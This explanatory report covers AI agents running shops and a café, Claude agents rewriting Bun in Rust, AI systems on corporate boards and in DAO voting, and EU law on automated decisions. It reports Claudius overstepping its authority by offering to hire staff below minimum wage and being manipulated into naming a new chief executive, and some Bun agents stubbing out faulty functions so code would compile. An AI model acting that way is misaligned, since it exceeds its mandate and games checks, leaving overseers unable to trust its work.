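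### The AI-run shop and its successors

The most detailed public record of AI agents running small businesses comes from Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents with real tools and money. Its first real-world business was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices.

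Claudius lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025. Employees talked it into large discounts and bought tungsten cubes from it for well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including customer records and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering.

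Anthropic considered one of the most effective changes to be a procedure that required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Several things changed at once, so the results cannot show how much each one helped. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made Claudius's job easier.

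Adding an AI supervisor worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But while Cash refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up the full revenue from a sale. Anthropic suggested that Cash shared Claudius's weaknesses because both used the same underlying model. In a table of signing powers, a second signature is useful because a different person may spot what the first one missed, so two copies of one model provide less protection.

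Claudius also went beyond its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer, although it had no right to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. It also announced that an employee had become the real chief executive after someone claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name he had suggested. People had to reverse this. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters later tested the system and manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

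In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to full-sized businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The lease commits the company to $270,000, so people made the largest financial decision and left smaller ones to Luna.

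Luna chose the goods, set the prices and opening hours, and selected staff. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for busy weekends, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. At that point, the store had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. By September, Luna's funds had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for.

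Accounts differ on how much authority Luna has. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs runs its stores and cafés on the premise that no human makes decisions. A lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. But an SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to stay on the sales floor, though he also called it a decent manager.

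In the store's first dismissal, Luna was a recommender, and it made the recommendation only after people prompted it. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had stopped applying it. Andon Labs told Luna to find the policy in its stored notes and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

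Andon Labs also employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay. Its staff step in when Luna unexpectedly cancels a shift, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. These arrangements protect workers from some of Luna's mistakes, whatever happens to the store's budget.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits and advertised for staff. By May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. AP notes that much of the money went on one-off setup costs.

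Mona was worse at routine ordering. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the small café. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that the baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the bakery's deadline on others, when staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

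Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs offered a possible explanation, reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a past order drops out of that window, Mona no longer takes it into account and may order the same thing again. If this is right, a cap per order would not help, because each purchase could be reasonable on its own. A separate program could check every order against the café's stock and refer large quantities to a person.

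The café was still struggling in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

The losses alone are weak evidence about AI management, because new shops and cafés often lose money and Andon Labs did not run matching ones with human managers. The errors are more informative: the agents repeated orders and did not apply an attendance policy, which suggests that they had trouble keeping track of a business over months, even though they could handle complicated tasks such as obtaining permits. Andon Labs set up the businesses to find such weaknesses, so the results don't show how often these errors would occur at a company with tighter controls.

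### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Programmers using Zig must manage much of a program's memory themselves, and mistakes had caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust can detect many of these mistakes before the program runs.

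The original contained 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner supervised the work alone, and the agents finished it in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. By Sumner's own estimate, three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that a rewrite expected to take nine months can take two years or more. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he mostly used a version of its Claude Fable 5 model that was not yet public.

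He put much of his effort into designing the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then had agents analyse how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He read the resulting documents himself and tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

One agent translated each file, and at least two others looked for faults in the translation. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections. All the agents were copies of Claude, as in the AI-run shop, but the reviewers had a narrower task than Seymour Cash, who had to balance generosity to customers against profit.

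The process still failed several times. About two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a workspace began to interfere with one another's files. Sumner changed their instructions to ban the commands responsible and divided the agents among four workspaces. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile (turn it into a runnable program), some replaced faulty functions with placeholders, so he gave the reviewers stricter rules. He generally corrected the process that produced a fault instead of repairing the code by hand. Instructions weren't enough to stop some tests from using too much memory, so he set limits in the operating system, but the machine still crashed several times.

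The final change added 1,009,272 lines, too many for Sumner to read. He would have had to read about 64 lines a minute, day and night, for all 11 days. He read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences. He relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in. He accepted the new code only after it passed the full test suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped any tests. Even then, he did not immediately release it as a new version of Bun.

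Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults and says the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the previous one. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy. This confirms that the company put the code into use, but the figures for cost and faults come from Sumner.

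The Bun agents had a precise goal and a detailed test of whether they had met it, and their mistakes stayed inside a development project until Sumner accepted the code. Luna and Mona had to make a profit, which takes months to measure, and their mistakes reached staff and customers immediately. These differences probably help to explain why one person could supervise so much work on Bun while people had to intervene often in much smaller businesses. The models also differed, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the conditions contributed.

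Sumner also had the kind of experience that Bainbridge worried later operators would lack. He had written the first version of Bun himself over a year, without AI, and had translated part of it from another language by hand. He could recognise a bad workaround and knew which parts of the process to test first. An engineer who joins the project now and only supervises agents will have fewer chances to learn these skills.

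## AI with a seat or a vote

A governance participant helps people set the rules that executors work under. At the manufacturer, it might have a place on the purchasing committee, which decides how far the factory may depend on one supplier. A few companies, governments and online organisations have given AI systems such roles, though the titles often suggest more power than the systems have.

| Place | What the rules allow | What it can change on the purchasing committee |
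|---|---|---|
| Observer | Receiving papers, attending and commenting | What members know and discuss |
| Official adviser | Giving advice that members must consider before deciding | The discussion, and also the timing if members cannot vote until they have the advice |
| Voting member | Casting one vote | The result, if the other members are closely divided |
| Delegate | Casting the votes of people who have handed theirs over | The result, more often the more votes it holds |

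### What one vote is worth

Suppose the committee has seven people and one AI system, and a policy needs five of the eight votes. Assume each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote for or against. The seven people can then vote in 2⁷ = 128 equally likely ways. The AI's vote decides the result only if exactly four people vote in favour, because its vote is then the fifth. There are 35 ways to choose four people out of seven, so the AI's vote decides the result in 35 of 128 cases, or 27%. Each person's vote decides the result just as often.

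The percentage doesn't show that the AI can block a narrow human majority but can't pass a policy that most of the people oppose. Without the AI, four votes out of seven would pass a policy. With it, a policy that only four people support also needs the AI's vote.

On a committee of six people and one AI, where a policy needs four votes to pass, the AI decides the result when the people split three to three. This happens in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of the people's votes, or 31%. The AI can then pass a policy that only half the people support.

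When committee members discuss a proposal and see the same papers, their votes are seldom as random as coin tosses. If each of the seven people has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, exactly four support it in only 2.3% of cases, so the AI's vote rarely changes the outcome.

An AI can affect a decision more by commenting before the vote than by voting. Suppose the seven people decide by simple majority and the AI is only an observer. If its comments raise each person's chance of voting in favour from 50% to 60%, the policy's chance of passing rises from 50% to 71%. If they lower each person's chance to 40%, the policy's chance falls to 29%. The observer can therefore change the chance of passing by 42 percentage points. A silent AI with a vote can change it by only 27 points, from 23% if it votes against to 50% if it votes in favour. The ten-point effect on each person is an assumption,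 and it might be smaller for members with good information of their own.

### Boards that use AI without giving it a vote

Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in May 2014 that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. Vital assessed companies developing treatments for age-related diseases, and the firm said the program would have an equal vote on investments. Legally, Vital was only an observer. Dmitry Kaminskiy, one of the firm's partners, later told the *Nikkei Asian Review* that the firm treated it as a board member with observer status.

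Kaminskiy also said that the directors had agreed not to make an investment unless Vital's analysis supported it. This agreement gave Vital more real authority than a vote would have, because its analysis could block an investment that all the other directors wanted, which a single ordinary vote could not do. The directors could have ended the agreement whenever they liked, so formal authority stayed with them.

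International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, created an AI observer post on its board in 2024. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) describes the system, Aiden Insight, as following discussions live and offering data, analysis and recommendations. Directors have less time to check a comment made during a meeting than one in papers received a week earlier.

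In April 2026, the British bank Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that executives and directors use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material and reduce human bias. According to Mail.ru's summary of a report in *The Times*, its main use so far is to help senior managers prepare for meetings. The agent is therefore an advisor, although it is commonly called a "board bot".

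Pippa Begg, chief executive of the agent's developer, Board Intelligence, told Birchall that AI might eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree with directors, but she called giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn of the recruitment firm Odgers knows of boards that have given an AI system a seat and a vote, though he says this is very uncommon.

Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, according to Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ. A tied board that follows an AI system's answer has in practice given it a casting vote, and the minutes may show only that a director changed their mind. Asking AI for objections is safer. Birchall describes a director who has AI argue against every proposed acquisition, which leaves the board to judge the arguments.

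### SKAI at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund

The best-documented AI board member with a vote is SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which owns large state companies in energy, transport and mining. It has $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The Kazakh government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Six days later, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as an independent digital member with voting rights.

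At its first meeting, in October, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge over nine months. A data tool could have supplied the same figures. The government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), describes SKAI as a member with voting rights but records no votes. Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive at the time said SKAI "voted on all the items".

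In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items (BAQ.KZ, 2026, *SKAI в «Самрук-Казына»*). It had produced an opinion on each item and based its vote on that opinion. It had voted for almost everything, as had the other directors.

That is 18 to 42 votes. Few, if any, can have decided a result, because the other directors also voted in favour. The agreement also does not show that SKAI's judgment was good. The fund had given it all the board's documents since 2008, so it may have learned to support the kinds of proposals the board usually approves. Its reasons for voting against a proposal would be better evidence of what it adds.

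The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders asked the country's financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. According to a January 2026 report by the Russian news agency TASS, the regulator replied that only a natural person, meaning a human being, may be a director of a joint-stock company, including a state-owned one. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility.

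Samruk-Kazyna had cited the special law that governs the fund, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, notes that this provision covers who chooses the directors but not who may serve as one. General company law also applies unless the special law provides otherwise. The regulator's case looks stronger on this point, though its reply was an opinion and not a court ruling.

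SKAI remained on the fund's board. In 2026 the fund's railway company, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy, applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, as The Standard reported in *Kazakhstans railway company Kazakhstan Temir Zholy files for Hong Kong IPO*. According to a section of the company's draft listing document, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, the government appointed SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". The section's description of the board does not mention a vote.

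The official figures for the size of the board include SKAI, although "additional" could mean that it does not count. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) reports the board's size whenever a person joins or leaves. The first notice, *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), covers a change on the day before SKAI's election. Later notices from December 2025, April 2026 and May 2026 give totals that are correct only if SKAI counts as a member.

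| Date of the change | Official size of the board | People on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 December 2025 | 8 | 7 |
| 25 March 2026 | 7 | 6 |
| 24 April 2026 | 8 | 7 |

If each member has one vote and a proposal needs a majority of the whole board, SKAI could have broken a tie between the six people on the board in early April 2026. By May the board had seven people, and SKAI could only have blocked a narrow majority of them.

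Sources disagree on whether SKAI is an independent director. According to Ospanov, the fund told the stock exchange that it was. Yet Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report for 2025, lists four independent directors among the eight members, and all four are people. The difference matters because only independent directors may sit on the fund's audit committee. SKAI would also be an odd choice for an independent role, since it uses a government ministry's language model and runs on a computer owned by one of the fund's companies.

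Samruk-Kazyna's wider plans may shift more authority to AI than SKAI's single vote does. The fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes more than 35 AI agents in areas such as procurement, finance and legal support. The fund plans to extend them to its companies from 2026, and it wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. "Support" could mean anything from a forecast to a complete recommendation, so it is unclear from the target how much authority the agents will have.

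SKAI's future is uncertain. On 1 December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's boards of directors as ineffective and demanded a package of reforms within a month, Kemelova reports. The fund also got a new chief executive that day.

### Ministers and cabinet advisers

Albania's Diella has a grander title than SKAI but a weaker formal position. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister for public procurement and said it would help to free government contracts from corruption. However, Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to sit in parliament to be ministers, so the president's decree gave Rama himself responsibility for creating and running the virtual minister.

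Diella's title gives it no vote in the cabinet. Its authority depends on how officials use it in each tender. If it only checks that bids include the right documents, it is a data tool. If it ranks the bids and officials approve the top-ranked one, it largely chooses who gets public money. An unsuccessful bidder would need to know which of these happened, and which official had the power to reject the ranking.

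In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. An advisory member has no vote, but one system that advises a whole government could have great influence. An error in its economic forecasts, for example, could reach the cabinet and several boards at once, and their agreement might then be mistaken for independent confirmation.

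### Who may be a director

In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. German law has the same rule for the management board of a stock corporation. In the United Kingdom, a company can be a director of another company as long as at least one director is a natural person, and Hong Kong has a similar rule for most private companies. An AI system is neither a natural person nor a company, so it does not qualify for a board seat in any of these places.

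Where the law allows a company to serve as a director, an AI system could still control a board vote. Someone could set up a company, make it a director of a manufacturer, and have it vote however the AI recommends. The company would have formal authority and legal duties, while the AI would have real authority. A court could try to hold the company and the people behind it responsible, but anyone claiming damages would recover little from a company with no money.

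Directors also face limits on what they can delegate. A Delaware board may assign work to managers and committees, but it must keep overall direction of the company. Its directors can't vote by proxy, because shareholders are entitled to each director's own judgment. A director who promised always to vote as an AI system recommended would technically comply with the proxy rule but undermine its purpose.

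In Kazakhstan, a director may not delegate the role. Ospanov notes that SKAI depends on people to upload its documents and configure how it takes part, and that someone may have to sign its ballots. A court might regard this as delegation. The question of ballots matters in practice because, as Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports, the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting.

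Delaware law gives directors more freedom to use AI as a source of information. Section 141(e) of its corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care, on matters the directors reasonably believe are within the experts' competence. The section refers to an expert as a "person", so it does not clearly cover an AI system. A director is probably safer relying on a finance chief who has used AI and checked the result than on the AI's output alone.

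Relying on people doesn't excuse carelessness either. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had not informed themselves properly when they approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute presentation, without reading the agreement. Directors who approve a merger based on a one-page AI summary could face the same criticism.

### When an AI vote carries a resolution

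If the law does not recognise an AI system as a director, the natural first step is to recount the votes without it. On a board of six people and one AI, a resolution supported by three people and the AI has a majority of four out of seven. Without the AI's vote, it has the support of only three out of six, which is not a majority, so it fails.

The answer is less clear when the board has seven people and an AI. If four people and the AI vote in favour, the resolution has five of eight votes. Without the AI, it still has the votes of four of the seven lawful directors, so the company could argue that it stands. A unanimous resolution would pass without the AI's vote, but it may still fail if too few people attended. If a meeting needs half of the board, three people and an AI are enough on a board of eight, but three people are not enough on a board of seven.

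A decision can stand despite a flaw in the vote. In Delaware, a company can ratify a defective act or ask a court to validate it. In the UK, a person's acts as a director are valid even if their appointment later turns out to be defective. The UK rule refers to a person, so it may not validate an AI's vote.

Someone with the right to sue must also object. According to Ospanov, Kazakh law lets a director challenge an unlawful decision if they were absent or voted against it. A shareholder can do so if the decision harms their interests or the company's. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI and is unlikely to complain. A director could still sue, but the directors have apparently agreed with one another on almost everything.

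Investors still face some risk, because the board decides on matters such as share sales, large borrowings and the purchase of major stakes in other companies. Ospanov advises anyone doing business with the fund to seek a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because of SKAI's involvement. For the company, this is a drawback of giving AI a vote, since as an observer the AI could offer the same analysis without putting any resolution in doubt.

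### The case for artificial fiduciaries

Directors are fiduciaries, so they must act in the company's interests and not their own. They owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and decide responsibly, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI system could take on this role.

Florian Möslein notes in *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018) that company law assumes human decision-makers. He argues that directors can delegate individual tasks to a machine but must keep overall management of the company and supervise the delegated work. He also suggests that directors may one day have a duty to use AI, if it becomes much better than people at some of their work. These two duties would be in tension, because directors would have to supervise a system used mainly because it outperforms them.

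In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller think that AI will mostly assist human managers at first, but that later systems could run whole companies, probably starting with subsidiaries. Company law now relies heavily on the fear of personal liability to control how directors behave, which does not work on software. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore expect the law to focus more on the goals that people give such a company, and on ensuring it can pay for the harm it causes, for example through compulsory insurance.

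Suppose the manufacturer moved its purchasing into a subsidiary that was run by AI and had 50,000 euros. If the subsidiary cancelled a contract and owed a supplier 400,000 euros, the supplier could lose 350,000 euros, while the manufacturer would usually lose only what it had invested. Compulsory insurance would move the loss to an insurer, which would have a reason to examine the system before covering it.

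Zhaoyi Li makes the most direct argument for AI directors in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which proposes that suitable AI systems serve as independent directors alongside people. Human independent directors often have little time for the company, depend on its managers for information and may be reluctant to oppose the colleagues who helped choose them. An AI system could read every document and has no friendships or career to protect. Li argues that the law could adapt the duties of care and loyalty to such a system instead of excluding it.

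This criticism of human directors is fair, but an AI director would not necessarily be more independent. The managers it is supposed to check could choose the system, write its instructions and decide which documents it receives. At the manufacturer, a chief executive who wanted to keep a failing supplier could leave complaints about late deliveries out of the system's files, whereas a human director might hear about them from a foreman. To make an AI director independent, shareholders or an outside body would need to control the system and give it access to information that doesn't depend on those managers.

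Another difficulty is responsibility. "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law," McEnteggart told Birchall. Insurance could compensate the company, but it would not replace the fear of a lawsuit that might make a human director more careful. Supporters can answer that shareholders care more about good decisions than about punishment, and that designers can test software in ways nobody can test a director. But the tests would have to cover rare and important decisions, such as whether to sell the company, for which there are few past examples with known right answers.

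Different boards could also make the same mistakes. If hundreds of companies gave a seat to systems based on one model, a weakness in that model would affect all of them. Freebairn raises a related worry that directors within a board could fall into groupthink if they rely on a tool that few of them understand.

Li's argument is strongest for closer, better-informed scrutiny of managers. An AI observer with full access to documents and a right to record its objections in the minutes could provide much of this without a vote. A vote adds something only when directors ignore a sound objection. Giving the AI a vote for those cases requires confidence that it is right more often than the people it outvotes, and the published record of SKAI contains no evidence of whether it is.

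### Voting with tokens

The requirement for a human director does not apply in the same way to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. One token usually gives one vote, and a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, tracks who holds the tokens. Members might vote on how to spend a common fund or what fees a service should charge. In some DAOs, a program carries out successful proposals automatically, so nobody has to approve a payment after the vote.

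The voting program checks how many tokens an account controls but not who is using the account. An AI system with access to an account that holds tokens can therefore vote like any other member. Many DAOs also let members delegate their votes, and the delegate can be an AI system.

Low turnout makes delegates more powerful. Suppose an AI delegate controls 10 of a DAO's 100 tokens. If the holders of only 20 other tokens vote, the AI casts a third of the votes, and its opponents need more than 15 of the other 20 to defeat it.

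Legal responsibility in a DAO can be unclear even when all the voters are human. In a 2024 case about Lido DAO, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed on the basis that the organisation could be a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its debts. Someone who lets an AI agent vote with their tokens may therefore be risking more than the tokens are worth.

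### Agreement with human voters

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 past proposals from major DAOs. For each proposal, the system read the text, retrieved records of earlier discussions and cast a simulated vote. Capponi and colleagues report that its choices agreed strongly with those of the human voters and with the token-weighted results.

An AI's agreement with official vote results can differ greatly from its agreement with individual voters. If 90 people with one token each vote against a proposal, and one person with 200 tokens votes in favour, the proposal passes by 200 to 90. An AI that votes in favour agrees with the official result but with only one of the 91 voters. High agreement with token-weighted results may therefore mean agreement with a few large holders.

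Neither measure shows that the AI voted well. If 95 of every 100 proposals pass, a program that always votes in favour will match 95% of the results. A more useful test would focus on proposals that failed or were closely contested. It would also have to exclude discussions that reveal which side was winning, because an AI could otherwise score well by following the majority.

An AI could agree with the voters every time and still choose badly, because the voters can be wrong. If a DAO pays for a marketing campaign that brings in no new users, an AI that opposed the campaign made the better choice, even though it disagreed with the members. To measure the quality of an AI's choices, researchers would have to decide in advance what each proposal should achieve and check the result months later. This is harder than comparing votes, and they could never observe what would have happened if a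 proposal had gone the other way.

Judging AI voters by their agreement with existing voters also has a practical drawback, because the more closely an AI matches those voters, the less its vote changes. Such an AI might still save time for members who would otherwise read every proposal, but it would do little to correct a DAO's mistakes.

### AI votes at Arbitrum

Event Horizon tried to increase participation in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network for processing transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. The DAO delegated voting power to Event Horizon, whose participants could influence how that power was used without buying large numbers of tokens.

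Event Horizon then introduced AI agents to vote on participants' behalf. The DAO did not renew the arrangement.

Agents can increase the number of votes cast without involving more people in decisions. Someone who sets an agent's preferences once and never looks at a proposal has delegated their judgment as well as their vote. The votes may also reflect fewer distinct opinions than there are agents. If 100 agents use the same model and have similar instructions from their owners, an error in how the model reads a proposal could affect all 100 votes.

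To check whether agents represent their owners, a DAO could ask a random sample of owners to vote on some proposals before seeing how their agents voted. If owners and agents disagreed on 20 of 100 votes, either the agents were misrepresenting their owners fairly often or the owners had changed their minds. The DAO could then ask owners to renew their instructions every few months and cancel the delegation of anyone who did not reply.

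## Where the law separates assisting from deciding

Company law mostly settles who may hold a seat on a board. Other laws give people affected by a decision, such as borrowers or job applicants, rights that depend on how much of the decision a machine made. These laws apply to a decision on a job application, but almost none of them apply to an order for components, because it decides nothing about a person.

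Suppose the manufacturer advertises for a buyer and receives 200 applications. It could use AI software in three ways:

- Sorting: the software copies each applicant's qualifications and work history into a table. The recruiter reads the applications and decides whom to interview.
- Weighing: the software also gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how well they would do the job. The recruiter reads every application and considers the score along with everything else.
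- Cut-off: the recruiter rejects all 140 applicants who score below 60, and signs the list without opening their applications.

Formally, the software is only a data tool in every version, but under the cut-off it determines who has no chance of the job. Lawmakers and courts draw the line between assisting and deciding in different places, so one law may prohibit a use of the score that another does not cover.

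### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

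A company cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having someone sign each decision. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned in the same way about Uber, the ride-hailing company. It held that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, because the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic role.

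The manufacturer's cut-off would probably fall under Article 22 for the same reason. The company could hardly claim that automation was necessary for a contract, because the 2018 guidance accepts automated sifting by an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but one recruiter can read 200. Weighing seems to fall outside the article, as long as what the recruiter reads can change the result.

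### When a score counts as the decision

The legal position is less clear when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union and usually called SCHUFA by lawyers, after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

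Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The SCHUFA dispute was over whether a score is a decision at all. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that refusing credit is the kind of decision the article covers.

The court held that it can be. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. It then relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case that too low a score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Since lenders drew so strongly on the score, producing it already affected the applicant significantly.

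The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the lender could not, because lenders generally do not have that information. The applicant would then have no way to obtain the explanation she was entitled to. To avoid this gap, the court treated producing the score as the automated decision, which is prohibited unless an exception applies.

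In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based its ruling on the score's real authority rather than the lender's formal authority. But it gave no percentage for how strongly someone must draw on a score. If the manufacturer's recruiter interviews one of the 140 applicants who score below 60, a low score leads to rejection in over 99% of cases. If she interviews 35 of them, the figure is 75%, and the outcome of a lawsuit would be much harder to predict.

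A high percentage could also mislead a court, because a recruiter who reads every application might independently reject the same people. The company could check this by giving a second recruiter some of the low-scoring applications without their scores. If he wants to interview a quarter of those applicants and the first recruiter interviewed none of them, the score is probably deciding who is rejected.

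The judgment fits a hiring score best when an outside firm produces the score on its own account, as SCHUFA did. If the manufacturer runs the software itself, the same company has the score and can reject applicants, so the gap that worried the court does not arise. The only question is then whether the manufacturer's own rejections are automated.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under its version of Article 22, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The manufacturer could then defend its cut-off without having to explain why nobody read the 200 applications. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

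The change may not become law. A draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to remove it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It then had to agree a final text with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. In mid-November the amendments were still proposals, so Article 22 applied as the court had interpreted it.

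Other parts of the package could matter as much to a rejected applicant, who often needs to see her data to learn whether a score decided her case. Lewis Silkin notes that the Council would let organisations treat a request for data as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention". *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used data requests to defend their rights.

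### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems by what they are for. It lists uses that it treats as high-risk, and the list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption is open to a system intended for any of these purposes:

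- a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
- improving the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a document
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files

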